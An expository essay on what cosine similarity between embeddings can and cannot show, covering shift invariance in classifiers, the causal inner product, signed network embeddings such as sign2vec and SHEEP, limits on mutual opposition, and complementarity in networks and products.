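An obvious fix is to subtract the mean unembedding from each unembedding. Adding t to every vector also adds t to the mean, so all shifted versions of a classifier have the same centred cosines. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adopts centred unembeddings as a convention, without loss of generality.

But the centred cosine of two labels depends on the other labels. Suppose a classifier has the labels u and v from above and a third label. If the third is at (−1.5, −1.5), the mean is already zero and the cosine of u and v stays at 0.8. If it is at (0, 0), the centred cosine is 0, and if it is at (0.75, 0.75), it is −1. Yet for any f, the odds between u and v are the same in all three classifiers.

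Nielsen also showed that after centring, labels with a low cosine can still both have high probability for the same input, and that fixing the vectors' lengths does not prevent such mismatches. For example, the vectors (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1) are centred (they add up to zero) and have length 1 and pairwise cosines of −0.5, apart from rounding. For f = (0, 10), their scores are 5, 5 and −10, so the first two labels each have a probability of about 50%.

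A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar probabilities either. The log of the odds between two labels is f·(u − v), where f is the activation and u and v are the labels' unembeddings. If u and v have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98, they are √(2 − 2×0.98) = 0.2 apart. If f has length 50 and points along u − v, the labels' scores differ by 10, which makes one label about 22,000 times as probable as the other. If f also has length 1, the scores differ by at most 0.2, and neither label can be more than about 1.22 times as probable as the other. So the cosine limits the odds once we know the lengths of the unembeddings and the activations.

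### Label combinations and rankings

Cosines between unembeddings are more informative in a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately and assigns label y when f·g_y is positive, so one input can get several labels. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) proved in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosines of all pairs together determine the sign pattern, which is the set of label combinations the classifier can produce. This is because the cosines fix the label vectors' relative directions, and the vectors' lengths don't affect the signs of the scores.

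The three vectors from the last example add up to zero, so their scores do too, whatever f is. The classifier therefore can't assign all three labels or reject all three, but the other six combinations are possible. Two labels with a cosine of 1 always occur together, and two with a cosine of −1 never do. At any cosine in between, even 0.9 or −0.9, the classifier can assign both labels, either one alone, or neither.

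A shift changes a sigmoid classifier's outputs, because no denominator cancels the extra f·t. Nielsen and Grivas count word2vec as a sigmoid classifier, so the shift theorem does not apply to it.

Nielsen and Grivas ask which rankings of the labels, from most to least probable, are possible in a softmax classifier. The cosines between unembeddings do not determine which are possible. For example, three labels could have unembeddings A = (2, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (1, 1). C is the midpoint of A and B, so its score is always the average of theirs and it can never rank first alone. Doubling C to (2, 2) leaves all three cosines unchanged, but C now ranks first for f = (1, 1), with a score of 4, while A and B each score 2.

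The cosines between *differences* of unembeddings do determine the possible rankings, as Nielsen and Grivas also proved. C ranks above A when f·(C − A) is positive, so the signs of f's dot products with the differences determine the ranking. With C at (1, 1), the differences C − A = (−1, 1) and C − B = (1, −1) have a cosine of −1, so C can't rank above both A and B. With C at (2, 2), the differences are (0, 2) and (2, 0), which have a cosine of 0, so C can rank above both. Adding t to every unembedding also leaves the differences unchanged.

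### Other changes that leave outputs the same

Besides shifting the unembeddings, we can change the cosines without changing the outputs by multiplying every unembedding by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose. This keeps every score the same, so it works for sigmoid classifiers as well as softmax ones. It generally changes the cosines between differences of unembeddings, too. The cosines determine which label combinations or rankings are possible, but very different cosines can produce the same ones.

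Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a similar freedom in recommender systems. They studied linear models that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinate of every item vector by 10 gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.98. In either case, multiplying the same coordinate of every user vector by 10 keeps all the predictions the same.

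Whether training leaves this freedom depends on regularisation, the penalty that discourages large values. The model approximates X, a data matrix of users and items, by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. One common penalty discourages a large product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, leaves both the product and the penalty unchanged, so the cosines are arbitrary. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

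The other common penalty applies to XA and B separately. It prevents such rescaling, which makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines best measure similarity in meaning. They also cite evidence that the penalty on the product gives better predictions on new data, so a model that predicts better can have less meaningful cosines.

They illustrated the problem with simulated data from 20,000 users and 1,000 items, divided into five clusters. Three reasonable choices of D gave very different item cosines. They suggested two remedies: training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing users by their predicted scores for all the items, which don't depend on D. The second remedy fits *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), which takes from identifiability theory the principle that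 a measure of similarity should not change when the model's output distribution stays the same.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of such changes in trained networks by multiplying the activations before the final linear layer by an invertible matrix and adjusting that layer so that every prediction stayed the same. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the cosine between two inputs' activations changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list), which corresponds to about eight shared neighbours out of ten.

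In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was smaller, at 0.05, but the overlap was again 0.72. A more uneven matrix, which stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, changed the single nearest neighbour for about 37% of inputs. The networks were small and Cain inserted the matrices by hand, so these results show how sensitive cosines are to such changes but not how much cosines vary between networks produced by training alone.

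*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sets out which changes preserve which properties. It argues that researchers who make a claim about a representation should state which changes they regard as altering only its description.

| Changes allowed | Examples of what stays the same |
|---|---|
| Shifts, rotations and reflections | Distances between vectors |
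| The same, plus scaling everything equally | Angles between differences; which vectors are nearest neighbours |
| Shifts and any invertible matrix | Whether differences are parallel; the number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans |

A cosine of −1 between two differences stays the same even under the changes in the last row, because parallel differences stay parallel, but a cosine of 0.8 or 0 can change.

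### What training picks out

Nielsen's theorem shows that equivalent classifiers exist, but not that training would produce them. For the usual loss function, the gradient for label y's unembedding is f times the label's predicted probability, minus f if y is the correct label. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients of all the unembeddings add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the mean unembedding at its initial value, which is usually close to zero. Weight decay, which penalises the squared lengths of the vectors, also favours a mean of zero. Adam, a popular training method, can move the mean because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, but there is still some reason to regard the centred version as the natural one.

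Some language models use the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings. Adding t to these vectors would change the model's input as well as its output scores, so the equivalent model needs separate embeddings and unembeddings.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, even if equivalent models have different angles. But they argue that these angles belong to the model's parameters and the way it was trained, not to the function it computes. Researchers would have to show that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before drawing more general conclusions.

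The theorem is also about unembeddings, not activations. Adding a vector s to every final activation would change label y's score by s·g_y. This amount differs between labels, so the probabilities would change.

Some activations inside a language model do have arbitrary cosines, however. An attention head computes where to attend from dot products between two kinds of vector, queries and keys. In ordinary dot-product attention, we can multiply all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse of the transpose without changing how the head works. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function, although this doesn't show that it works badly in practice. The same change does not affect the residual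 stream, the running activation that each layer reads and updates, so it gives no reason to doubt cosines there, where researchers do much of their probing and steering.

### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) address the same freedom by replacing the ordinary dot product. They represent a concept such as male→female by the average difference between the unembeddings of word pairs like *king* and *queen*, so adding the same vector to every unembedding has no effect. Multiplying the unembeddings by an invertible matrix can still change the angles between these concept directions. To choose among the possible angles, they require two concepts to be at right angles if they are causally separable, meaning that each can vary freely of the other. English→French and male→female are causally separable,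 because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't become both French and Russian.

An inner product that meets this requirement is a causal inner product. Park and colleagues use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. It gives less weight to directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot. Suppose that their variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The concept directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but their causal inner product is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0.

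Multiplying every unembedding by A turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

The causal inner product is therefore the same in all equivalent models related by shifts and invertible matrices. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place contexts and tokens in a shared space.

The formula assumes that if a word is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on a causally separable concept. Knowing that the word is French, for example, should be little help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the two values are uncorrelated.

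Even with this assumption, many inner products meet the requirement. They differ in one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. Causally separable concepts stay at right angles whatever the numbers are, but the angles between related concepts change. Suppose a concept combines two separable concepts, X and Z, in equal parts. Its cosine with X is 0.71 if the inner product weights X and Z equally, 0.95 if it gives X nine times the weight of Z, and 0.32 if it gives Z nine times the weight of X.

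Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, while related concepts formed visible groups, such as the ten about verb forms and the four about pairs of languages. According to the theory, multiplying a concept's direction by Σ⁻¹ should give a vector that changes that concept and leaves separable ones alone when added to the final activation. After "Long live the", adding the vector for male→female made *queen* the most likely next word instead of *king*. The vector also left the odds between *King* and *king* unchanged. These steering results support the method more strongly than the right angles do, because they test the model's outputs.

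The right angles are in dispute. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Park and colleagues, extended the approach to categories such as *animal* and *mammal*. Its theory predicts, for example, that the vector for *animal* is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for *mammal* and *animal*. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on other categories and found the same pattern for made-up categories of unrelated words, such as *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, and even for random, untrained unembeddings. They also found that words for joy were spread around zero on the axis for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.

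They attribute this to whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the unembeddings equal variance in every direction. This turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the token vectors at right angles to one another, and any invented classification of the tokens would then show the predicted pattern. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in so many dimensions are still nearly at right angles.

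Park's team agreed that the original experiments didn't have enough baselines, and added some. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the right angles remained, because the words used for *mammal* were still among those used for *animal*. When they estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, only the real unembeddings kept the right angles. This suggests that the hierarchy result is not only a product of whitening and high dimension. They also estimated a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, so opposite emotions don't point in opposite directions in this geometry either.

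*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. It aligned the two languages' activations with a rotation, with or without whitening them first. Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, whitening with the real covariance worked better than no whitening in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with a fake covariance that had the same variances but along random directions did so in 51.0%. The directions that the causal inner product singles out therefore made no measurable difference.

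This is weaker evidence about the formula's original use, because Park and colleagues restricted their claims to unembeddings and final activations, not intermediate layers. Acharya and colleagues also computed their covariance separately for each language, without subtracting the mean. But they found that vectors from activations and vectors from unembeddings can differ greatly even at the last layer. In 14 of their 17 models, concept directions from activations were clearly more aligned than random directions with the axes along which unembeddings vary little. In the four models where they compared differences between unembeddings for the same kinds of concept, those differences aligned more with the axes along which unembeddings vary most.

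## Networks of friends and enemies

Most word embeddings put opposites close together because nothing in their training data marks them as opposites. A signed graph distinguishes opposites by connecting nodes, such as people or words, with positive links for friends or synonyms and negative links for enemies or antonyms. Large signed graphs come from Epinions, a product-review site where users mark whom they trust and distrust, and from the technology site Slashdot, where users name friends and foes.

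We can write such a graph as a table with 1 for each positive link, −1 for each negative link and 0 where there is no link. Cosine similarity also ranges from −1 to 1, so it could be high for friends, zero for strangers and negative for enemies. Whether an embedding works like this depends on how it uses the signs.

### Why ordinary methods put enemies close together

DeepWalk, a widely used method for embedding networks, uses a training method from word embeddings. As Chen, Perozzi and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Network Embeddings*, it starts at a node, follows a random link to another node, and repeats this to get a sequence. It then treats the sequences as sentences and the nodes as words, so nodes that often occur near each other get similar vectors. The walk is as likely to follow a negative link as a positive one, so two enemies appear in each other's contexts, much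 as *hot* and *cold* do in text.

*Distributed Representations of Signed Networks* (Islam, Prakash and Ramakrishnan, 2017) points out that a method that uses only the strength of each link, and not its sign, can place someone closer to a bitter enemy than to a mild friend. Ignoring negative links doesn't solve the problem, because enemies are then treated as strangers and may still end up fairly close.

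Treating a negative link as a negative distance also fails. *Signed Networks* (Diaz-Diaz, Candellone and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of three nodes in a row, joined by links of length −1 and 1. The distance from the first node to the third is 0, although they are different nodes. A route that goes back and forth over the negative link gets shorter with every crossing, so there is no shortest route.

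### Two camps or many

Structural balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider began in the 1940s, describes which combinations of friends and enemies are stable. *Positive and Negative Relationships*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2010), works through the four possible triangles among three people who all know one another. The last column refers to a looser version of the theory by James Davis.

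| Links | Situation | Balanced | Weakly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | Three friends | Yes | Yes |
| + − − | Two friends with a common enemy | Yes | Yes |
| + + − | Someone whose two friends are enemies | No | No |
| − − − | Three mutual enemies | No | Yes |

A triangle is balanced if the product of its signs is positive. Suppose Anna and Ben are enemies, and so are Ben and Carl. The product of these two signs is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The triangle is therefore balanced only if Anna and Carl are friends, which matches the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend.

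In 1953 the mathematician Frank Harary proved that if every triangle in a group is balanced, either everyone is friends or the group splits into two camps, where people in the same camp are friends and people in different camps are enemies. We can see why by putting Anna and all her friends in one camp and all her enemies in the other. Any two of Anna's friends must be friends with each other, or they would form a + + − triangle with her. Any two of her enemies must also be friends, or the triangle would be − − −. Each of her friends must be an enemy of each of her enemies, or there would again be a + + − triangle.

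One dimension is enough to represent two opposing camps. If everyone in one camp is at 1 and everyone in the other is at −1, any two friends have a cosine of 1 and any two enemies have a cosine of −1.

Davis argued that three mutual enemies may feel little pressure to form an alliance. Weak balance therefore rules out only triangles with two friendships and one enmity (+ + −), and allows any number of camps. If Anna, Ben and Carl are all enemies, each is a camp of one. They can't all be on opposite sides of zero on a number line. If Anna is at 1 and Ben is at −1, Carl has to share a side with one of them.

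In real networks, the enemy of an enemy can be either a friend or an enemy, according to *Deep Network Embedding for Graph Representation Learning in Signed Networks* (Shen and Chung, 2019). Easley and Kleinberg suggest that it depends on what a negative link means. If Epinions users distrust each other over politics, someone who distrusts your opponent may well agree with you. But if A distrusts B's advice on electronics because A knows more, and B distrusts C for the same reason, then A should distrust C even more. This second kind of distrust ranks users, and cosine similarity can't show which of two users ranks higher.

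### Three ways to use the sign

Islam and colleagues' method, sign2vec, trains enemies to have negative dot products. For an undirected graph, it looks for vectors x that maximise

Σ r σ(s xᵢ·xⱼ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

The sum runs over all links, r is the strength of a link and s is its sign, 1 or −1. A dot product of 2 contributes 0.88 for a friend but only 0.12 for an enemy, and a dot product of −2 does the reverse. When two vectors are at a right angle, the contribution is 0.5 for either. The sum is therefore larger when enemies point in opposite directions than when they are at a right angle, whereas counter-fitting, the method from the section on opposite words, stops pushing antonyms apart once they reach a right angle.

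The method also uses balance theory to guess the relation between nodes that have no direct link. It takes random walks and multiplies the signs of the links along each walk, so an enemy's enemy counts as a friend. It then adds these guesses to the training examples. Two walks between the same nodes can give different signs only if the network contains an unbalanced cycle. When they do, the method uses the sign from the shortest path.

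In directed networks such as Epinions, where A can distrust B without B distrusting A, each node has one vector for its outgoing links and another for its incoming links. Training adjusts the dot product between A's outgoing vector and B's incoming vector. Each node's final embedding concatenates its two vectors, so training doesn't directly set the cosine similarity between two nodes' final embeddings.

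SiNE, also from 2017, requires only that friends be more similar than enemies. *Signed Graph Representation Learning* (2024), a survey, describes it as the first deep learning method for signed graphs. For each user i with a friend j and an enemy k, Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Signed Network Embedding in Social Media*, minimise

max(0, f(xᵢ, xₖ) + δ − f(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here f is a similarity score between −1 and 1, computed by a small neural network trained together with the vectors. The penalty is zero once the friend's score exceeds the enemy's by at least δ, set to 1. Users with only positive links nearby get an imaginary enemy, so that training still draws them towards their friends.

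This objective doesn't determine the angles between the vectors. The first layer of f computes W₁xᵢ + W₂xⱼ + b, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b is a constant vector. We can add the same vector t to every node's vector and subtract (W₁ + W₂)t from b. This can change the angles without changing any of f's similarity scores. A similar shift leaves a softmax classifier's outputs unchanged. Only a small penalty on large values favours one choice of t over another.

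On Epinions, SiNE's mean distance was 0.058 between friends and 0.120 between enemies. The distances for sign2vec, on a larger version of the network, were 0.86 and 1.64. The ratio is about 0.5 in both cases, even though only sign2vec trains enemies to have negative dot products. Relative distances therefore can't show whether enemies' vectors point in opposing directions. For example, a user at (10, 0) is three times as far from an enemy at (10, 3) as from a friend at (10, 1), but the cosine with the enemy is 0.96.

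Babul and Lambiotte (2023) based their method, *SHEEP*, on physics. Positive links act like springs that pull nodes together, and negative links push them apart. The method minimises the energy

Σ Aᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|²

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 for friends, −1 for enemies and 0 for strangers. Enemies would fly apart forever, so the method fixes the sum of the squared coordinates. The solution then comes directly from the eigenvectors of a matrix. An older alternative gives each pair of enemies the energy |xᵢ + xⱼ|², which is lowest when they are at exact mirror points on either side of the origin. SHEEP rewards only the distance between them.

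SHEEP still puts enemies in opposite directions if the network consists of two camps and everyone knows everyone else. Its coordinates always add up to zero, so the camps end up on opposite sides of the origin. In other networks, enemies can be on the same side. Babul and Lambiotte describe three mutual enemies whose best distances are 2, 3 and 5, which fit on a line at −2, 0 and 3. Shifting these positions so that they add up to zero gives about −2.3, −0.3 and 2.7, so the first two enemies have a cosine of 1.

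They also propose testing whether a network has two camps by comparing its lowest possible energy with the energies after randomly shuffling the signs among the links. In a simulated network with two camps of 50, the energy was 12.2 standard deviations below the average for shuffled signs. It was still 4.9 standard deviations below after they flipped each sign with a probability of 20%.

### A graph of adjectives

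Islam and colleagues also applied sign2vec to words. They built a graph of 4,579 adjectives from WordNet, with 10,708 synonym links and 7,044 antonym links. In the resulting embedding, synonyms were 0.71 apart on average and antonyms 1.77. If all the vectors had length 1, these distances would correspond to cosines of 0.75 and −0.57, since |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A better test of the vectors is to predict relations that were not in the training data. Islam and colleagues learned the vectors from half the links and used logistic regression to predict the signs of the rest. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for synonyms and antonyms. Answering "synonym" every time would score 0.376.

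| Method | Macro-F1 for the sign of a link | Percentage of words with correct tone |
|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.478 | 52.8 |
| SiNE | 0.401 | 62.6 |
| sign2vec without guessed relations | 0.795 | 72.9 |
| sign2vec | 0.788 | 83.8 |

Node2vec is related to DeepWalk and can't use negative links, so its low score shows how much the signs matter. Sign2vec's score of 0.788 depends on giving the classifier the absolute difference between the two words' vectors, entry by entry. When the classifier was given the two vectors joined end to end instead, sign2vec scored only 0.412. A linear classifier can't compare the two words by itself, so its input has to contain the comparison. Absolute differences are also the same for (*hot*, *cold*) and (*cold*, *hot*), which avoids the word-order problem that limited Luisto's linear classifier.

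The published version of the paper, *SIGNet*, reports a lower result for the signs. Its method was 72.2% accurate, compared with 60.3% for node2vec, the same accuracy as answering "synonym" every time. With two classes, macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy, so a macro-F1 of 0.788 would require an accuracy of at least 78.8%. The method still does clearly better than guessing, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

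The last column of the table shows how well a classifier could predict from a word's vector whether the sentiment dictionary SentiWordNet labels its tone positive or negative. Sign2vec learned its vectors without these labels, so the synonym and antonym links seem to sort many adjectives into two groups, roughly as balance theory predicts. The guessed relations improved the predictions of tone, but not those of the signs of links.

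Related concepts can have distant vectors. In this embedding, antonyms ended up far apart even though they are strongly related. A list of a concept's nearest neighbours would leave out its antonyms, so researchers looking for related concepts should also check the most negative cosines.

But sign2vec is trained on the sign of every link, whereas a language model learns mainly from text, where opposites are rarely labeled as such. The experiment therefore shows that an embedding can store a relation as opposition, but not that language models do so.

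### How many concepts can oppose one another

Even an embedding that receives the signs can't make a large group of concepts all strongly opposed to one another. Take k vectors of length 1, and suppose that every pair has a cosine of −c or lower. The squared length of their sum is the sum of all their dot products. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, which contributes k in total. The other k(k − 1) dot products are at most −c each. A squared length can't be negative, so:

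0 ≤ |u₁ + … + uₖ|² ≤ k − k(k − 1)c

c ≤ 1/(k − 1)

Two enemies can have a cosine of −1, but the cosines between three mutual enemies can't all be lower than −0.5, and those between ten can't all be lower than about −0.11. These limits are the same in any space with at least k − 1 dimensions, where k is the number of enemies.

SHEEP reaches this limit exactly. For n nodes that are all enemies of one another, each vector has a squared length of (n − 1)/n and each pair has a dot product of −1/n, so every cosine is −1/(n − 1). Three such vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four to the corners of a tetrahedron. In simulations, Babul and Lambiotte found that two dimensions best represented networks with three camps and five dimensions best represented networks with six, although noise sometimes changed the result for six.

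The limit matters for concepts that exclude one another, such as colours or days of the week. The seven days are like seven mutual enemies, and if the cosines between them are all equal, they can't be lower than −0.17. For 30 mutually exclusive concepts the limit is −0.034, which is smaller in magnitude than the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors in 768 dimensions (0.036), so a single cosine of that size would look like chance.

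Some pairs can be more strongly opposed if others are less so. If a model arranges the seven days of the week in order around a circle, at equal distances, Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Thursday, although Monday is equally incompatible with both. The average over all pairs is −0.17, which is again the lowest possible for seven vectors. So mutually exclusive concepts don't always have a strongly negative cosine, and can even have a positive one.

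Averaging over all pairs makes a small negative cosine easier to detect, but researchers have to be careful about subtracting the mean. If we subtract the mean of k vectors from each of them, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If these also have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(k − 1), whatever they represent. Even three synonyms could have an average cosine of −0.5 after this step.

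The limit also means that a sigmoid classifier can't make three labels mutually exclusive, because it can keep two labels from occurring together only if their cosine is −1. A network can store two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, but it has to represent exclusion in larger groups differently. For example, the directions for the seven days of the week could all be at right angles to each other, with the model activating only one at a time. Researchers would discover this by checking which directions are active together, not by measuring the angles between them.

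## Products and proteins that fit together without being alike

Complementary things, such as a lock and its key, are positively related, so many methods for embedding networks place them close together, as they do friends. In *Complementarity in Complex Networks*, Budel and Kitsak (2020) argue that this causes errors. Researchers developed most of these methods for social networks, where similar people tend to know one another, and then applied them to proteins, words and companies, which often connect because they differ.

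### Two locks and one key

Similarity is roughly transitive: if A is like B and B is like C, then A is usually like C. Complementarity is not. Suppose one key opens two locks. Each lock fits the key, but the locks don't fit each other. If an embedding places things that fit together close to each other, the triangle inequality limits how far apart the locks can be:

d(lock 1, lock 2) ≤ d(lock 1, key) + d(key, lock 2)

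The same inequality holds for angles. If the key has a cosine of c with both locks, and c is not negative, the cosine between the locks is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. The cosine between the locks must be positive unless c is about 0.71 or lower.

The locks are alike, so it is reasonable for them to be close. But closeness can now mean either that two things are alike or that they fit together, and anyone who assumes the second will wrongly conclude that one lock fits the other. Budel and Kitsak give a real example from a network that links words to their antonyms. *Rest* and *relax* are both linked to *work* and *play*. Many methods for finding missing links select pairs with neighbours in common, so they would link *rest* and *relax* as antonyms, although they are synonyms.

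The first and last products in a chain of purchases may not even be alike. *Knowledge-aware Complementary Product Representation Learning* (Xu and Ruan, 2020) describes customers who buy a television, then an HDMI cable for it, then an adaptor for the cable. The adaptor neither resembles the television nor goes with it, but placing the cable close to both would also bring them close to each other.

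### Two points for each thing

Budel and Kitsak start from scientific collaboration. A task has two parts, each from a different discipline, and every researcher has some skill in both disciplines. Two researchers complement each other if one can do the first part and the other can do the second.

For proteins or words, nobody can list the tasks. Budel and Kitsak therefore assume that each skill in one discipline goes with a particular skill in the other, which lets them map both kinds of skill into a single space. Each node i then has two points, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the probability of a link between i and j is

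pᵢⱼ = 1 − [1 − p(d(xᵢ, yⱼ))] [1 − p(d(yᵢ, xⱼ))]

where p(d) falls as the distance d grows. A link is likely if the x of either node is close to the y of the other. Distances between points of the same kind, x to x or y to y, measure similarity instead.

Giving each item two points, x and y, separates fitting together from being alike. Suppose two locks each have x = 2 and y = 8 on a number line, and a key has x = 8 and y = 2. The key fits both locks because the distance from each lock's x to the key's y is 0. The locks are alike because they have the same x and the same y, but they don't fit each other because the distance from one lock's x to the other's y is 6. The model also handles chains. If the television's x is near the cable's y, and the cable's x is near the adaptor's y, the television and the adaptor can still be any distance apart.

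An ordinary embedding is the special case in which x and y are the same point for every node. A single node whose x and y are the same fits copies of itself, like a molecule that binds to others of the same type.

One might hope to get back to ordinary similarity by joining the two points into one longer vector. Budel and Kitsak reject this, because two things can complement each other perfectly without their longer vectors matching. Some algebra shows what happens instead. Suppose we score a pair by dot products between vectors of different kinds, xᵢ·yⱼ + yᵢ·xⱼ. If m = (x + y)/√2 and n = (x − y)/√2, then

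xᵢ·yⱼ + yᵢ·xⱼ = mᵢ·mⱼ − nᵢ·nⱼ

If the vectors' lengths are fixed, two things fit best when they agree in m and are opposite in n. A key and its lock, for example, have the same pattern but opposite shapes. *Hot* and *cold* similarly had a shared part c and a difference d. The dot product of the longer vectors adds the two terms instead of subtracting the second, so the ordinary cosine of a perfectly matched pair is 0 when m and n have equal lengths.

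### Proteins, food webs and friends

Budel and Kitsak tested the two-point model on five networks in which they expected complementarity to matter: antonyms, protein interactions in humans and in yeast, a prehistoric food web from the Messel shale in Germany, and friendships on hamsterster.com, a social site for hamster owners. All five contained few triangles, about as many as random networks in which each node keeps the same number of links. A comparable model with one point per node produced far too many triangles. Both models could produce many quadrangles (loops of four links).

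To test the model's predictions, they removed half of each network's links at random, fitted the model to the rest, and ranked the unlinked pairs by the sum of their two cross-distances, x to y and y to x. The model predicted the missing links more accurately than DeepWalk, node2vec or its own one-point counterpart. It was more accurate than singular value decomposition, an older technique that also gives each node two vectors, in only three of the five networks.

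Two vectors per node are not enough for good predictions, though. A network version of GloVe also has them, but it did worse than the two-point model. Budel and Kitsak suspect this is because its random walks bring together nodes that merely share a neighbour.

The most accurate method in these tests, L3, used no embedding. It comes from research by Kovács and colleagues on protein interactions, and it looks for paths of three links. If proteins A and C both bind to B, they probably have similar surfaces, so a protein D that binds to C may also bind to A. The path A–B–C–D therefore suggests a link between A and D, while the two-link path A–B–C suggests only that A and C are alike.

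Even the better methods missed many links. On the antonym network, the two-point model's average score for precision and recall was 0.0035, where 1 is perfect. With half of the links hidden, a random ranking would score roughly 0.0002. The model is much better than guessing, but most of its top candidates would still be wrong.

Talaga and Nowak proposed a way to estimate how much similarity and complementarity each contribute to a network. Budel and Kitsak summarise it as using triangles to indicate similarity and quadrangles to indicate complementarity. In the geometric model, complementary things lie as far apart as the space allows, like opposite points on a sphere. All the keys that fit a lock are therefore close to one another, so they are not linked and form no triangles. But two locks that share one key tend to share others, which creates quadrangles.

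In this picture each thing needs only one vector, and a lock and its key have a cosine of −1, as do two enemies in a signed network with two camps. It works less well for chains, such as a television, a cable and an adaptor, because the vectors for the television and the adaptor would both have to point opposite to the cable's, and so in the same direction.

By this measure, most of the biological networks that Talaga and Nowak studied are mainly complementary, while social networks can have a good deal of both patterns. Budel and Kitsak conclude that no network follows only one pattern.

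### Substitutes and complements in a shop

Economists call two products substitutes if a buyer would choose one instead of the other, such as two similar phones, and complements if they are useful together, such as a phone and a charger. Shops often compare products using embeddings of their descriptions and photographs. *Can Complementary Signals Bridge Similarity Islands?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the average cosines for both kinds of pair in four categories of Amazon products.

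| Category | Text, substitutes | Text, complements | Images, substitutes | Images, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Sports | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Clothing | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Electronics | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Complements have much lower cosines throughout, but the way the pairs were labelled may account for part of the gap. The paper doesn't explain how it labelled them. Elsewhere, it sorts the products that people buy together with a given item by cosine, treating the closest as substitutes and the more distant as complements. If these labels came from the same procedure, the substitutes were bound to have higher cosines.

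The comparison also lacks random pairs, so we can't tell whether complements are closer together than unrelated products. A single threshold would not separate complements from substitutes across categories, because the average for complements in electronics, 0.62, is only about one standard deviation below the average for substitutes in clothing.

A list of nearest neighbours can miss almost all of a product's complements. The products most often bought with one military backpack had a median rank of 3,872 when ranked by text similarity to it. Yang and colleagues shift each product's text vector slightly towards its more distant co-purchases, which improved that median rank to 1,441 and raised the mean cosine from 0.34 to 0.47. They chose this example because the shift was large, so it is not typical. Their full recommendation system, which also uses a network of co-purchases, placed 3%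 to 7% more of the products that users later chose in its top 20 than the best earlier system did.

### One vector as context and one as target

Xu and Ruan give each product two vectors instead of relying on closeness. They use the context vector when the product is already in the basket and the target vector when it is a candidate for the next purchase. The score for buying product j after product i is the dot product of i's context vector and j's target vector. In the example below, rows are products already bought and columns are candidates.

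| Already bought (context vector) | Television, target (0, −1) | Cable, target (1, 0) | Adaptor, target (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cable (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptor (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

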